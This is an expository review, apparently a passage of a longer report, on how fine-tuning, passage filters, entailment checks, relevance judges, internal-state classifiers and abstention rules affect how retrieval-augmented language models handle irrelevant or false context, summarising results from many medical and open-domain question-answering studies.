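Further training can help a model reject wrong knowledge, but the result depends on what the training examples contain. Models trained on questions mixed with distractors usually cope better with distractors. Training in a subject such as medicine has not reliably had that effect. In one trial, models gave more wrong answers after training than before, even with "I don't know" added to the training answers.

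Subject training, distractor training and abstention training are all forms of fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Subject training could give the model facts to check a passage against. If it has learned that the maximum dose of a drug is 30 mg, it starts out assigning that answer a higher probability relative to the 45 mg in a faulty document. Distractor training could teach the model to pick out the evidence, so that a misleading passage reduces the correct answer's relative probability by less. Abstention training could teach it to decline to answer when neither the context nor its memory supplies an answer.

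### Training in a subject

Few studies give the same bad context to both general models and models further trained on a subject. The direct comparisons come from medicine, and similar tests for law and software are hard to find. Medicine is still a useful field to test, since Kim and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval can make medical answers slightly worse.

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added an irrelevant sentence to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The sentence reused a medical term from one of the wrong options, either in another sense ("The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer") or about somebody else. In one case, the patient's aunt mentioned a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar, and GPT-4o wrongly diagnosed the patient with low blood sugar. Accuracy fell by these averages:

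| | Term used in another sense | Condition of another person |
|---|---|---|
| General open models | 10.9% | 10.6% |
| Medical open models | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Commercial models | 3.8% | 3.7% |

The differences between the general and medical open models are small enough to be due to chance. Two of the medical models, Meerkat and UltraMedical, were built from Llama-3-8B, so comparing them with it is fairer. Both scored higher than Llama-3-8B on the ordinary questions, but only Meerkat resisted the distractions better. UltraMedical did slightly worse, though the difference was not significant. Better medical knowledge was therefore not enough to resist the distractions, which makes sense because no medical fact contradicts the claim that the aunt's friend has low blood sugar.

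Medical knowledge should be more useful against false medical claims. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a false claim supporting one of the wrong options. In another version, the prompt had a false claim for every wrong option and a true statement for the right one. The table compares Google's medical model MedGemma with two general models of similar size:

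| | Right with no claims added | Right answers lost after one false claim | Right answers lost with true and false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 65.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6% | 59.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0% | 65.1% | 41.1% |

MedGemma did no better than the general models when given one false claim, and clearly worse when it had to choose between true and false claims. However, after a single false claim, 46.0% of MedGemma's originally right answers changed to the option that the claim supported, compared with 54.7% of Gemma 4's. The rest of MedGemma's newly wrong answers were options the claim didn't support, so the added text seems to have disrupted its answers more generally.

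These figures can't isolate the effect of medical training, because MedGemma comes from the older Gemma 3 family. Reviewers with medical training also judged only 73% of a sample of the claims to be clearly false, so some changes of answer may have been reasonable. The results still show that a medical model can be a worse choice than a newer general one, even for medical questions.

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) compared a medical model with the general model it came from. They took reports of real clinical trials and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a SIM card, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. They asked which treatment had the better outcome, and let the models answer "Uncertain". Even with a prompt that encouraged skepticism, the substitutions raised the rate of "Uncertain" answers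 by an average of only 13 percentage points or less in each of the nine models. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical version of Qwen2.5-7B, was no more sensitive to the substitutions than the general models.

A model shouldn't need medical training to recognize that a SIM card doesn't treat disease. The models expressed uncertainty about the absurd treatments more often without the trial reports, so they had some relevant knowledge but didn't use it when given the reports. More knowledge of the same kind wouldn't fix that. Some of the answers may also have been fair summaries of the altered reports, since the models were asked for a conclusion from "these studies".

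Older medical models give mixed results even with helpful material. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering*, gave two of them 20 retrieved medical documents for each MedQA question. MEDITRON-70B improved from 51.7% to 57.4%, but PMC-LLaMA-13B fell from 44.5% to 38.8%. Ngo and colleagues left both models out of their tests with irrelevant and false documents. In neurosurgery, *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) reports that distracting medical language lowered the accuracy of every model tested, whatever its training domain.

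### When the new facts do not stick

Subject training can also cause hallucinations without any bad context. In *TriageRAG*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) cite two studies, Gekhman et al. (2024) and Kang et al. (2025), as showing that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know encourages it to hallucinate. One plausible reason is that this training rewards the model for stating answers it can't recall, and the model may learn the habit of answering anyway more easily than it learns the facts.

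When Yoran and colleagues trained a model to handle irrelevant passages, they tried to avoid teaching it to hallucinate by removing simple questions that a larger model, a version of GPT-3, couldn't answer. This only partly guarded against the problem, because the smaller model might not know everything the larger one knew, and the retrieved passage might not supply the answer.

In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model retains new facts after fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library called Lamini. The test questions were very similar to the training questions, yet about 18% of the answers were wrong. Another 38% were right but included details that weren't in the reference answer. The model's answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for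 the reference answers. The model was less reliable when it had to reason about the new function names.

The study has no error rate for the same questions before fine-tuning, so it can't show that the training caused the errors. It also didn't give the model misleading passages, so its relevance here is indirect. A company that trains a model on its own documentation can't assume that the model has learned the facts well enough to catch a mistake in a retrieved page.

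### Training with distractors

Distractor training tries to change how a model uses context, and it needs few new facts. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. They paired each question with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, chosen with equal probability, and always trained the model to give the correct answer. Before training, random passages lowered accuracy on all five question sets they tried. After training, the model did about as well with random passages as a model fine-tuned without retrieval, and it still benefited from good passages.

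Tianjun Zhang and colleagues proposed a similar method, RAFT, in 2024. As Varshney and Yadav describe it, RAFT trains a model on answers written by GPT-4, with the gold document placed among distractors. Some examples contain only distractors.

Amiraz and colleagues tested whether harder distractors make better training material. They took 800 questions from Natural Questions and gave each one five passages, chosen in one of three ways. Two of the training sets used ordinary search results, with or without a reranker. For the third, they collected the most distracting passages they could find or generate. Half of its examples had one gold passage and four hard distractors, and the other half had five hard distractors. Without a gold passage in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B then answered this many test questions correctly:

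| Test questions | No fine-tuning | Trained on search results | Trained on reranked results | Trained on hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 12.8% | 21.0% | 19.9% | 32.0% |
| PopQA | 8.7% | 16.6% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| TriviaQA | 39.8% | 56.8% | 58.4% | 68.9% |
| WebQuestions | 19.0% | 28.4% | 30.4% | 36.8% |

Eight hundred examples can't have taught the model the answers to all these other questions. The model must already have stored many of those answers but failed to use them when the prompt was full of distractors, and training made them more accessible.

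When the gold passage was present, training on hard distractors helped slightly less than training on ordinary results. On Natural Questions, the model trained on hard distractors answered 59.8% of those cases correctly, compared with 62.4% and 63.2% after training on ordinary results and 56.7% before any fine-tuning. The choice of training passages also mattered for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Without a gold passage, its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 15.2% to 13.3% or 11.5% after training on ordinary results, but rose to 21.4% after training on hard distractors.

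Harder passages may not fully explain the result, because the hard training set also had more examples without a gold passage. Half of its examples lacked one, compared with probably around 30% of the ordinary examples, judging by the makeup of the test questions.

Amiraz and colleagues also counted only right answers. The untrained model may have abstained on many of the questions it missed, and the trained one may have guessed. When the gold passage was missing, 68% of the trained model's answers on Natural Questions still weren't right, so hallucinations could have risen along with accuracy.

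Stronger models seem to need less elaborate training. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, compared several training methods on four question sets. One method, IRM, penalizes a model for performing unevenly across different kinds of retrieved material. With Llama-2-7B, IRM scored 46.7% on average, against 41.1% for the simpler method of training on a randomly chosen search result. With the newer Llama-3-8B, the simpler method did slightly better, at 48.3% against 46.9%.

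An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer, so some of the gain from fine-tuning comes from learning to give short answers. Llama-2-7B scored 2.2% without fine-tuning, which can't be a fair measure of what it knew. Comparisons between training methods are more informative. For Llama-3-8B, the worst method was to train only on documents that contained the answer. It averaged 41.4%, and on TriviaQA it scored 54.8%, below the 58.8% of the model without fine-tuning. This method had fewer training examples than the others because Ding and colleagues left out questions for which the search found no such document.

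### Why some examples should lack the answer

Varshney and Yadav's experiments show more clearly what goes wrong when the answer is always present. They adapted Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to medicine, science and computer science without labeled questions. The model wrote questions from passages in each subject, and the researchers kept those it could answer when shown the source passage.

An earlier method, SimRAG, also keeps a question only if the retriever finds the passage that the question came from. This filter improves the quality of the training data but removes every example in which retrieval fails.

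TriageRAG instead tests the model on each question four times without passages and four times with five retrieved passages. It then sorts the questions by result:

| Result | What it means | Treatment in training |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The model usually answers without passages | A few examples, to preserve the skill |
| Solved | The evidence is in the passages and the model usually uses it | Some examples, to preserve the skill |
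| Context failure | The evidence is there but the model often misses it | Practice in using the evidence |
| Retrieval failure | The model doesn't reliably know the answer and the evidence is missing | Practice in giving the right answer despite unhelpful passages |

To find out which part of this mattered, Varshney and Yadav put the source passage back into the retrieval-failure examples and left the rest of the method alone. They also tried choosing questions at random without SimRAG's filter. All the trained models in the table received retrieved passages during the test:

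| | Training examples without the evidence | Medicine | Science | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, closed-book | | 52.3% | 87.4% | 68.0% |
| Original model with passages | | 61.7% | 85.3% | 63.6% |
| SimRAG | 0% | 63.7% | 85.7% | 61.8% |
| Random choice | 10% to 46% | 64.2% | 87.5% | 67.6% |
| TriageRAG | 21% to 22% | 64.8% | 87.6% | 68.2% |
| TriageRAG with source passages put back | At most 2% | 63.7% | 84.3% | 61.9% |

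In computer science, putting the passages back lowered performance by about 6 points and eliminated the advantage over SimRAG. When the training passages always contain the answer, training does not reward the model for learning when to distrust a passage. The result held when Varshney and Yadav repeated the training with different random seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The sorting itself mattered less. In science and computer science, TriageRAG's lead over a random choice of questions was small enough to be due to chance with this model, although it reached 2.3 points with the larger Qwen3-8B in computer science. Most developers need only keep some training examples in which retrieval failed. In computer science, even the best training only brought the model's score with passages back up to its closed-book score, so retrieval still gave no benefit.

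The way the method handles retrieval failures also carries the risk that Gekhman's and Kang's teams found, because it trains the model to give answers that the passages don't contain and that the model often gets wrong. All 11 test sets were multiple-choice or had answers such as yes, no and maybe, and the researchers scored only accuracy. A model that learned to guess more confidently would not lose points on such tests. Varshney and Yadav acknowledge that their method teaches the model to answer when the context is unhelpful rather than abstain.

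### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Joren and colleagues tried to teach abstention directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral's 7B model on 2,000 questions with retrieved passages, using three versions of the training answers. The first kept every correct answer. The second replaced a random 20% of the answers with "I don't know". The third also replaced 20%, but only where a rater had judged the context insufficient. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often need several facts, the models then gave these responses:

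| | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no fine-tuning | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Correct answers only | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", at random | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", insufficient context | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama, no fine-tuning | 36.8% | 40.4% | 22.8% |
| Correct answers only | 39.4% | 27.6% | 33.0% |
| 20% "I don't know", at random | 39.2% | 28.6% | 32.2% |
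| 20% "I don't know", insufficient context | 38.0% | 30.4% | 31.6% |

Fine-tuning on correct answers alone eliminated Mistral's abstentions, and adding "I don't know" examples to the training data brought back very few. Llama retained more of its abstentions but also gave more wrong answers than before. On Musique, Mistral's share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% before fine-tuning to 68.6% after training on correct answers only, and adding either kind of "I don't know" example raised it to about 75%.

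The training labels probably explain much of this. When the answers to be replaced with "I don't know" are chosen at random, nothing in a question or its passages indicates which response is right. The model can learn that "I don't know" is sometimes acceptable, but not when to use it. Since 80% of the examples reward an answer, the model is usually better off answering.

Choosing examples with insufficient context should help, but 20% was too few to make the lesson consistent. In Joren and colleagues' sample from Musique, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context. If the training questions were similar, about

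$$0.554 \times 2{,}000 \approx 1{,}100$$

of them had insufficient context, and only 400 of those had "I don't know" as the target. In the other 700 or so, the model had to produce a specific answer from equally inadequate material. It therefore saw more examples of answering without enough evidence than of declining to.

The labels also didn't depend on whether the model could answer from memory. A better training set might reserve "I don't know" for questions that the model fails both with and without passages. TriageRAG's tests could identify many of these questions, but Varshney and Yadav used them to train the model to answer. Joren and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against a simple mixture of labels, but a more careful one might still work.

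### What carries over to new subjects

The best evidence of transfer comes from distractor training. Amiraz and colleagues trained only on Natural Questions, but accuracy without a gold passage also rose on the three other question sets. These are all general-knowledge questions with answers in Wikipedia, so the result is clearer evidence of transfer to new questions than to a new field.

Varshney and Yadav ran a harder test by first training Qwen3-4B on general questions with supporting passages. Before any subject-specific training, this raised its score with retrieval from 61.7% to 64.0% in medicine and from 85.3% to 86.0% in science, but lowered it from 63.6% to 61.9% in computer science. General training with passages therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement in every field. The effect may depend on how often the retriever misses the evidence in that field, and on whether the training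 included such misses.

Narrow training can transfer badly. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) fine-tuned models to carry out tasks in simulated environments. The models did well on easy tasks like those in training, but their performance collapsed on harder tasks they hadn't seen. In most cases they did worse than models that weren't fine-tuned but received records of past attempts. Fine-tuning with retrieved records in the prompt generalized better. The tasks required sequences of actions rather than answers to factual questions, so the results only loosely support the same approach in RAG.

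Training a model on a subject can help it reject false claims only about that subject, and the medical comparisons show that it may not help much even there. Joren and colleagues' training didn't teach reliable abstention on the kinds of question it used, so there was no reliable habit to carry over to other kinds.

When the context contains no gold passage, distractor training improves answers mainly by getting the model to use knowledge stored in its weights. If the weights hold nothing relevant, as with a question about a private contract, the model should abstain, but training it to answer every question doesn't teach it to do so.

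## How far do filters, thresholds and prompt instructions go?

Filters can remove much of the unhelpful context. In one medical study, retrieval hurt performance on its own but improved it when paired with a filter and better search queries. Prompt instructions are less reliable. All of these methods lose some useful passages or correct answers, and most of them let false passages through. Many of the common rules come from tests in 2023 and 2024 on models that are weak by current standards, so later tests are a better guide.

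### Fewer passages

Giving the model fewer passages exposes it to fewer distractors, but this helps only if the retriever ranks the useful passages first. In the medical study by Kim and colleagues, the top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 82% of the exam-style questions and 63% of the patients' questions. With 16 passages, the share of questions without any relevant passage fell to 37% and 25%.

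Kim and colleagues also tried different numbers of passages on five sets of medical questions. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with one passage than with 32 on four of them, including MedMCQA, where it scored 55.2% with one and 62.0% with 32. On the fifth, MedQA, it scored 65.0% with one and 63.6% with 32. More passages aren't always safer, though. Shuster and colleagues' chatbots hallucinated more with 25 documents than with five. Developers have to find the right number by testing, and it may differ between collections of documents.

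### A similarity threshold

A system can instead drop every passage that scores below a threshold. Garg, Raj and Anitha (2025), in *Structured Relevance Assessment for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, give an example of such a rule. They score passage $i$ by

$$S_i = \alpha\,\text{Sim}_i + \beta R_i, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1,$$

where $\text{Sim}_i$ is the similarity between the embeddings of the question and the passage, and $R_i$ rates the reliability of the source. The system compares the best passage's score with one threshold and the model's confidence in its own knowledge with another:

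| | The model is confident | The model is not confident |
|---|---|---|
| The best passage passes | Answer from both | Answer from the passages alone |
| No passage passes | Answer from parametric knowledge | "Unknown" |

Garg and colleagues tried this rule on three models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and give no scores for the same models without it, so their work illustrates the rule but doesn't show that it works. The table also suggests that the rule is weak against hard distractors, which usually score well on similarity and so prevent the "Unknown" response. If the model isn't confident, it then answers from the distractor alone, with little knowledge to check it against.

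Two cases from Kim and colleagues show that a passage can resemble a question without being useful. For "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", the retriever found passages about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film, and Llama described the character. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, the models correctly gave the length of the illness without retrieval, but gave the length of the flu season when they had retrieved passages about past flu trends.

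Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, measured how well retrieval scores predict whether passages will help. They defined the benefit for each question as

$$\text{gain} = \log\frac{\text{answer quality with passages}}{\text{answer quality without passages}},$$

and tested two models of 8 and 10 billion parameters on three question sets. Measures based on the retrieval scores mostly had correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with the gain. Even a correlation of 0.2 accounts for just 4% of the variation. A threshold on such a score may remove obvious rubbish, but it is a poor guide to whether the remaining passages will improve the answer.

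### Checking the answer against the passage

An entailment filter checks whether the model's answer follows from the passage. In the version by Yoran and colleagues, the model answers once with the passage and once without it (the closed-book answer). A much smaller model then estimates the probability that the passage entails the first answer. The system keeps that answer if the probability is at least 0.5 and otherwise uses the closed-book answer. The passage about Jason Gerhardt doesn't establish who plays Jason on *General Hospital*, so the system should return the closed-book answer, which was right.

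The filter made retrieval safer but less useful. Random passages lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-13B by more than 10 points on average, and the filter prevented most of this loss. With the top Google result, the filter kept retrieval from lowering accuracy on any of the five question sets, but it also reduced the gains. Yoran and colleagues examined cases where the filter gave a low score to a passage that had helped. In about half, the filter was wrong. In at least a third of the others, the answer was right but didn't follow directly from the passage, perhaps because the model had combined the passage with its own knowledge.

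Joren and colleagues saw similar strictness in another entailment model. Even when they gave it the correct answers, it identified only 73% of the sufficient contexts. In 2026, Dado and colleagues tested whether the difference in entailment between answers generated with and without passages could predict the benefit of retrieval. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.49. Dado and colleagues attribute the weaker results to entailment not accounting for the model's own knowledge.

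### Instructions and notes

A prompt can tell the model to ignore irrelevant text. According to Yoran and colleagues, Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that task-specific instructions, or worked examples with irrelevant context, could help with arithmetic. But when Yoran and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B random passages, it did better if the worked examples in the prompt contained no passages. They suggest that examples with passages encourage a model to rely on passages too much.

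In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of instruction on 16 open models. They paired each question with three versions of a five-document set: one document gave the answer, none did, or two gave contradictory answers. The prompts told the models to use only the documents, to refuse if the evidence was insufficient and to report conflicts. The researchers replaced real names with made-up ones so the models couldn't answer from memory. Guessing would classify a third of the cases correctly, and ten of the 16 models classified no more than 36% correctly with any prompt.

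Many of these models tended to answer every question. Four were base models, without training to follow instructions, so their failure isn't surprising. The scoring also looked for set phrases, and may have missed refusals in other words. The three most successful models show a different problem. These are the shares they classified correctly, averaged over four prompts:

| | Answerable | Insufficient | Conflicting |
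|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 66% | 94% | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 66% | 76% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 41% | 97% | 44% |

OLMo rarely answered without enough evidence, partly because it refused many questions it could have answered. An instruction that makes a model more cautious doesn't necessarily help it judge the evidence. Instructions to rely on the passage can also make a model more likely to repeat false information. GPT-5.1 followed more false passages after a prompt told it to check the passage and then answer from it.

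Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Note*, had the model write a note on each passage before answering. The note records whether the passage answers the question, supplies useful background or is irrelevant. In the last case, the model should answer "unknown" if it doesn't know the answer itself. GPT-4 answered this many questions correctly:

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
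|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 54.0% | 74.2% | 56.2% |
| Passages | 61.8% | 70.6% | 56.8% |
| Passages and step-by-step reasoning | 63.6% | 71.2% | 58.4% |
| Passages and notes | 63.8% | 74.6% | 58.8% |

Notes raised the average from 63.1% to 65.7%, but ordinary step-by-step reasoning already reached 64.4%. Notes helped most on TriviaQA, where they made up for the harm from the passages. On the other two datasets, they were barely better than ordinary reasoning.

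Current reasoning models already work through their material before answering, and hard distractors still mislead them, so notes are unlikely to solve the problem. In tests by Huq and colleagues, a step-by-step prompt scored highest with gpt-oss-20b, at 82%, but only 62% with Qwen3-4B, where two other prompts each scored 80%.

### A judge that orders a new search

Instead of asking the main model to assess the passages, a system can give the job to a separate judge. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) describes a judge that scores each passage and leads to one of three actions:

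| Verdict | When it applies | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | At least one passage scores above an upper threshold | Keeps the most relevant parts of the passages |
| Incorrect | Every passage scores below a lower threshold | Discards them and searches the web |
| Ambiguous | Anything in between | Combines the passages with a web search |

Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested the original judge with a different language model, Phi-3-mini. Without any new search, accuracy on PopQA questions about little-known entities was 54.4%, compared with 51.4% when the model just received the top passage. Adding a Wikipedia search for the ambiguous cases raised accuracy on those cases from 19.3% to 23.0%, but overall accuracy was lower, at 53.2%. These figures are hard to reconcile, and each comes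 from a single run, so the test gives little support for adding the search.

The judge did separate easy cases from hard ones. The system answered 78.1% of questions correctly after a "Correct" verdict, 19.3% after "Ambiguous" and 36.1% after "Incorrect". But the judge did badly on questions about religion, where its most common verdict was "Correct" even though the system answered only two of the 40 questions correctly. This was possibly because the passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer.

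Yalavarthi measured how much each word contributed to the scores in nine examples. Matching names mattered most. The word "Henry" raised the score of an article about Henry Feilden for a question about his occupation, and lowered the score of a passage about mitochondria. But the judge gave a low score to a passage that correctly answered who directed *Titanic*, perhaps because its training data included few film titles. Nine examples can't establish a general rule. If the pattern holds, though, such a judge would easily accept a passage about a different person with the same name, or one with the right name and the wrong fact.

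The thresholds also didn't carry over to a new subject. The scores run from -1 to 1, and the original thresholds for PopQA were 0.59 and -0.99. When Yalavarthi used them on science questions, the judge classified 88.3% as ambiguous. Accuracy hardly changed, at 85.2% with the judge and 84.8% without it, probably because Phi-3-mini had already learned much of the science in training. A judge that classifies most questions as ambiguous would be a bigger problem in a subject the model had learned less about.

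### The strongest result, from medicine

Kim and colleagues combined a filter with query rewriting. The language model first answers the question without passages, and the system uses this answer as a new search query. A version of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 3,200 passages that the medical experts had labeled, then removes irrelevant results. With up to 32 passages, Llama 3.1 8B scored as follows:

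| | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Filter | Rewriting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% | 61.8% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 63.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 21.8% |

The full system's best-known gains in this experiment, 12 points on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA, are measured against the model without retrieval. Ordinary retrieval alone produced most of the first gain and about half of the second, so the two remedies added only 2.8 and 3.8 points. The remedies helped more on MedQA, where ordinary retrieval had lowered accuracy. They added 10.4 points, which brought the model well above its score without retrieval. On MMLU-Pro, ordinary retrieval alone scored slightly higher than the full system.

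The filter makes many mistakes but can still help, because so many of the passages are irrelevant. Of the passages it keeps, 59% are relevant, and it keeps 66% of all the relevant ones. Among 16 passages, about 3.5 were relevant and 12.5 irrelevant. At those rates, the filter would keep about 2.3 relevant passages and 1.6 irrelevant ones, so it would remove almost 90% of the irrelevant passages but also lose a third of the relevant ones.

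The irrelevant passages that get through a filter are probably more misleading than average. Rerankers tend to let through harder distractors, and Amiraz and colleagues found that passages that mislead one model usually mislead others. A filter built from a language model may therefore accept the same passages that mislead the model writing the answer.

The filter also needed the experts' labels. Without fine-tuning, fewer than half of the passages that Llama kept were relevant. Of the passages GPT-4o kept, 70% were relevant, but it threw away two-thirds of the useful passages.

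Query rewriting increased the share of relevant search results from 13% to 32%. These figures are approximate because they rely on the filter's own classification of which results were relevant. Rewriting is also risky because a search based on a wrong first answer may find passages that seem to confirm it.

Stronger models have less to gain from the combined method. Compared with no retrieval, it raised GPT-4o's best scores by 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It did not significantly improve results on the other three sets, where GPT-4o already scored between 86% and 93%.

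### Deciding when to answer

Even after filtering, the remaining context may be insufficient. Abstaining whenever that happens would lose the correct answers that models give anyway. With the figures from Joren and colleagues, 554 of 1,000 questions would have insufficient context, and leading models would answer 35% to 62% of those correctly. The rule would therefore discard between

$$554 \times 0.35 \approx 194 \quad \text{and} \quad 554 \times 0.62 \approx 343$$

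correct answers. This is an illustration, not a measurement, because it combines figures from several datasets.

The rule would also prevent wrong answers, at most 360 in the first case and 211 in the second. If the penalty for a wrong answer is again $c$ times the reward for a right one, the rule would be worthwhile only if $c$ were above about 0.5 in the first case or 1.6 in the second. These values are minimums because models already abstain on some of these questions, so the rule would prevent fewer wrong answers and $c$ would have to be higher to justify it.

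Joren and colleagues propose a more selective method, which uses the sufficiency of the context as one clue alongside the model's confidence. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model repeatedly judge whether they were right. For commercial models, they asked for the two likeliest answers and their probabilities. A logistic regression then combines the clues. In terms of the chance that the answer is right, it has the form

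$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bu + ds)}},$$

where $u$ is the model's confidence and $s$ is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. The system learns $a$, $b$ and $d$ from questions with known answers, and abstains when the result falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, but should raise accuracy on those that remain. A hospital could set it high, and a quiz app low.

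The method raised accuracy on the questions the models answered by up to 2% to 10% compared with confidence alone, depending on the model and dataset. The gain was over 10% for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA at low coverage, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same dataset at about 70% coverage. There was no gain for Gemma on Musique because the regression set $d$ to zero, so sufficiency had no effect. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and Joren and colleagues suggest that its confidence already predicted most of the errors.

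The method for labeling sufficiency may have contributed. It split long contexts into chunks and counted a context as sufficient if any single chunk was. A Musique question often needs facts from several snippets, so this method could miss sufficient evidence spread across chunks.

### Reading the model's internal state

A model's internal state may contain better information about its context than its response shows. Huq and colleagues trained a simple classifier to label the documents as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting, using one layer of the internal state just before the model answers. Its accuracy ranged from 69% to 91% across the 16 models. A classifier that used only the words in the question and documents got 36%, so word choice alone doesn't explain the result.

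For the three models that responded best to prompts, the classifier recognized 84% to 94% of the conflicts. It also reduced how often the system answered when it shouldn't have, from 19–28% with prompts to 6–8%. But its overall accuracy for gpt-oss-20b was 82%, the same as with the best prompt.

This method is also less accurate on prompts that differ from those used in training. When the number of documents in the prompt rose from five to 20, the accuracy of a classifier trained on five fell from 84% to 68% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 86% to 81% for Qwen3-4B. Putting the question before the documents also lowered accuracy.

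On RAGTruth, a collection of more natural examples, four classifiers had 84% to 92% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.63 to 0.65. Macro-F1 gives each class equal weight, however rare, so the classifiers did much worse on at least one class than their accuracy suggests. For example, if 92% of cases were answerable, a classifier that labeled every case answerable would have 92% accuracy but a macro-F1 of about 0.48.

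Dado and colleagues used internal states for a different purpose, to predict whether retrieved passages would improve the answer. They trained small additions to the model, which estimate the quality of its answer with and without the passages before it writes either. The correlation with the actual gain was between 0.35 and 0.61, much better than with retrieval scores. They then let this prediction decide whether Falcon3-10B should use the passages. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 1:

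| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use passages | 0.380 | 0.317 | 0.623 |
| Always use passages | 0.477 | 0.525 | 0.764 |
| Use them when the prediction is positive | 0.501 | 0.530 | 0.782 |
| Perfect choice | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.821 |

On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the prediction captured about 30% of the possible improvement over always using passages. On HotpotQA it captured 8%, which could be due to chance. These results used the older retriever BM25, and bad retrieval gives a selector more mistakes to prevent. With a stronger retriever, the method did not improve Falcon's results on HotpotQA by any of three other quality measures, and it improved them on Natural Questions by only one.

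Dado and colleagues had 24,000 training questions from each dataset, so their results don't show that a predictor would work on a subject without such data. Reading internal states also requires access to the model's parameters, which users of most commercial models don't have.

### Checking sentences after the model writes them

The last chance to catch an error is after generation. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, measured how much less likely each sentence becomes when the context is removed. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the gap is

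$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p(y_t \mid \text{context}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{no context})\right],$$

where each probability also depends on the question and the earlier tokens. A small gap suggests that the sentence doesn't depend on the context, so the system marks it for review.

The table gives the chance that a method ranks a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one. Guessing would give 0.5.

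| | RAGTruth (mixed tasks) | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | RAGBench (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap and other measures, with training | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

With a small model, the gap scored 0.717 on RAGTruth using about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation. But it works poorly for short factual answers. A model that has memorized the answer assigns it a high probability even without the passage, so the method flags a supported answer as suspicious. It can also miss an unsupported sentence if the topic of the context makes that sentence's words more likely, an effect similar to contextual entrainment. Bouke recommends the method for choosing which sentences a person should check, not for deleting sentences automatically.

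### Why false passages get through

A passage that states "The capital of Germany is Munich" would pass most of these checks. It closely resembles the question, entails the answer "Munich", and counts as sufficient context. A model could note that the passage answers the question, and a check for unsupported sentences would find support for the answer. Even the classifier that reads internal states would probably accept the passage. Huq and colleagues replaced the real names in their documents with made-up ones, so they trained the classifier to label documents as sufficient even when their claims were false.

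A system can reject the passage only by comparing it with something else, such as another source or the model's own knowledge. Comparing sources works only if the retriever also finds a source that names Berlin. Comparing the passage with the model's own knowledge, as the confidence test in *ClashEval* did, works only for facts the model has learned. With a private contract, there may be no other source to retrieve, and the model may not have learned the facts.
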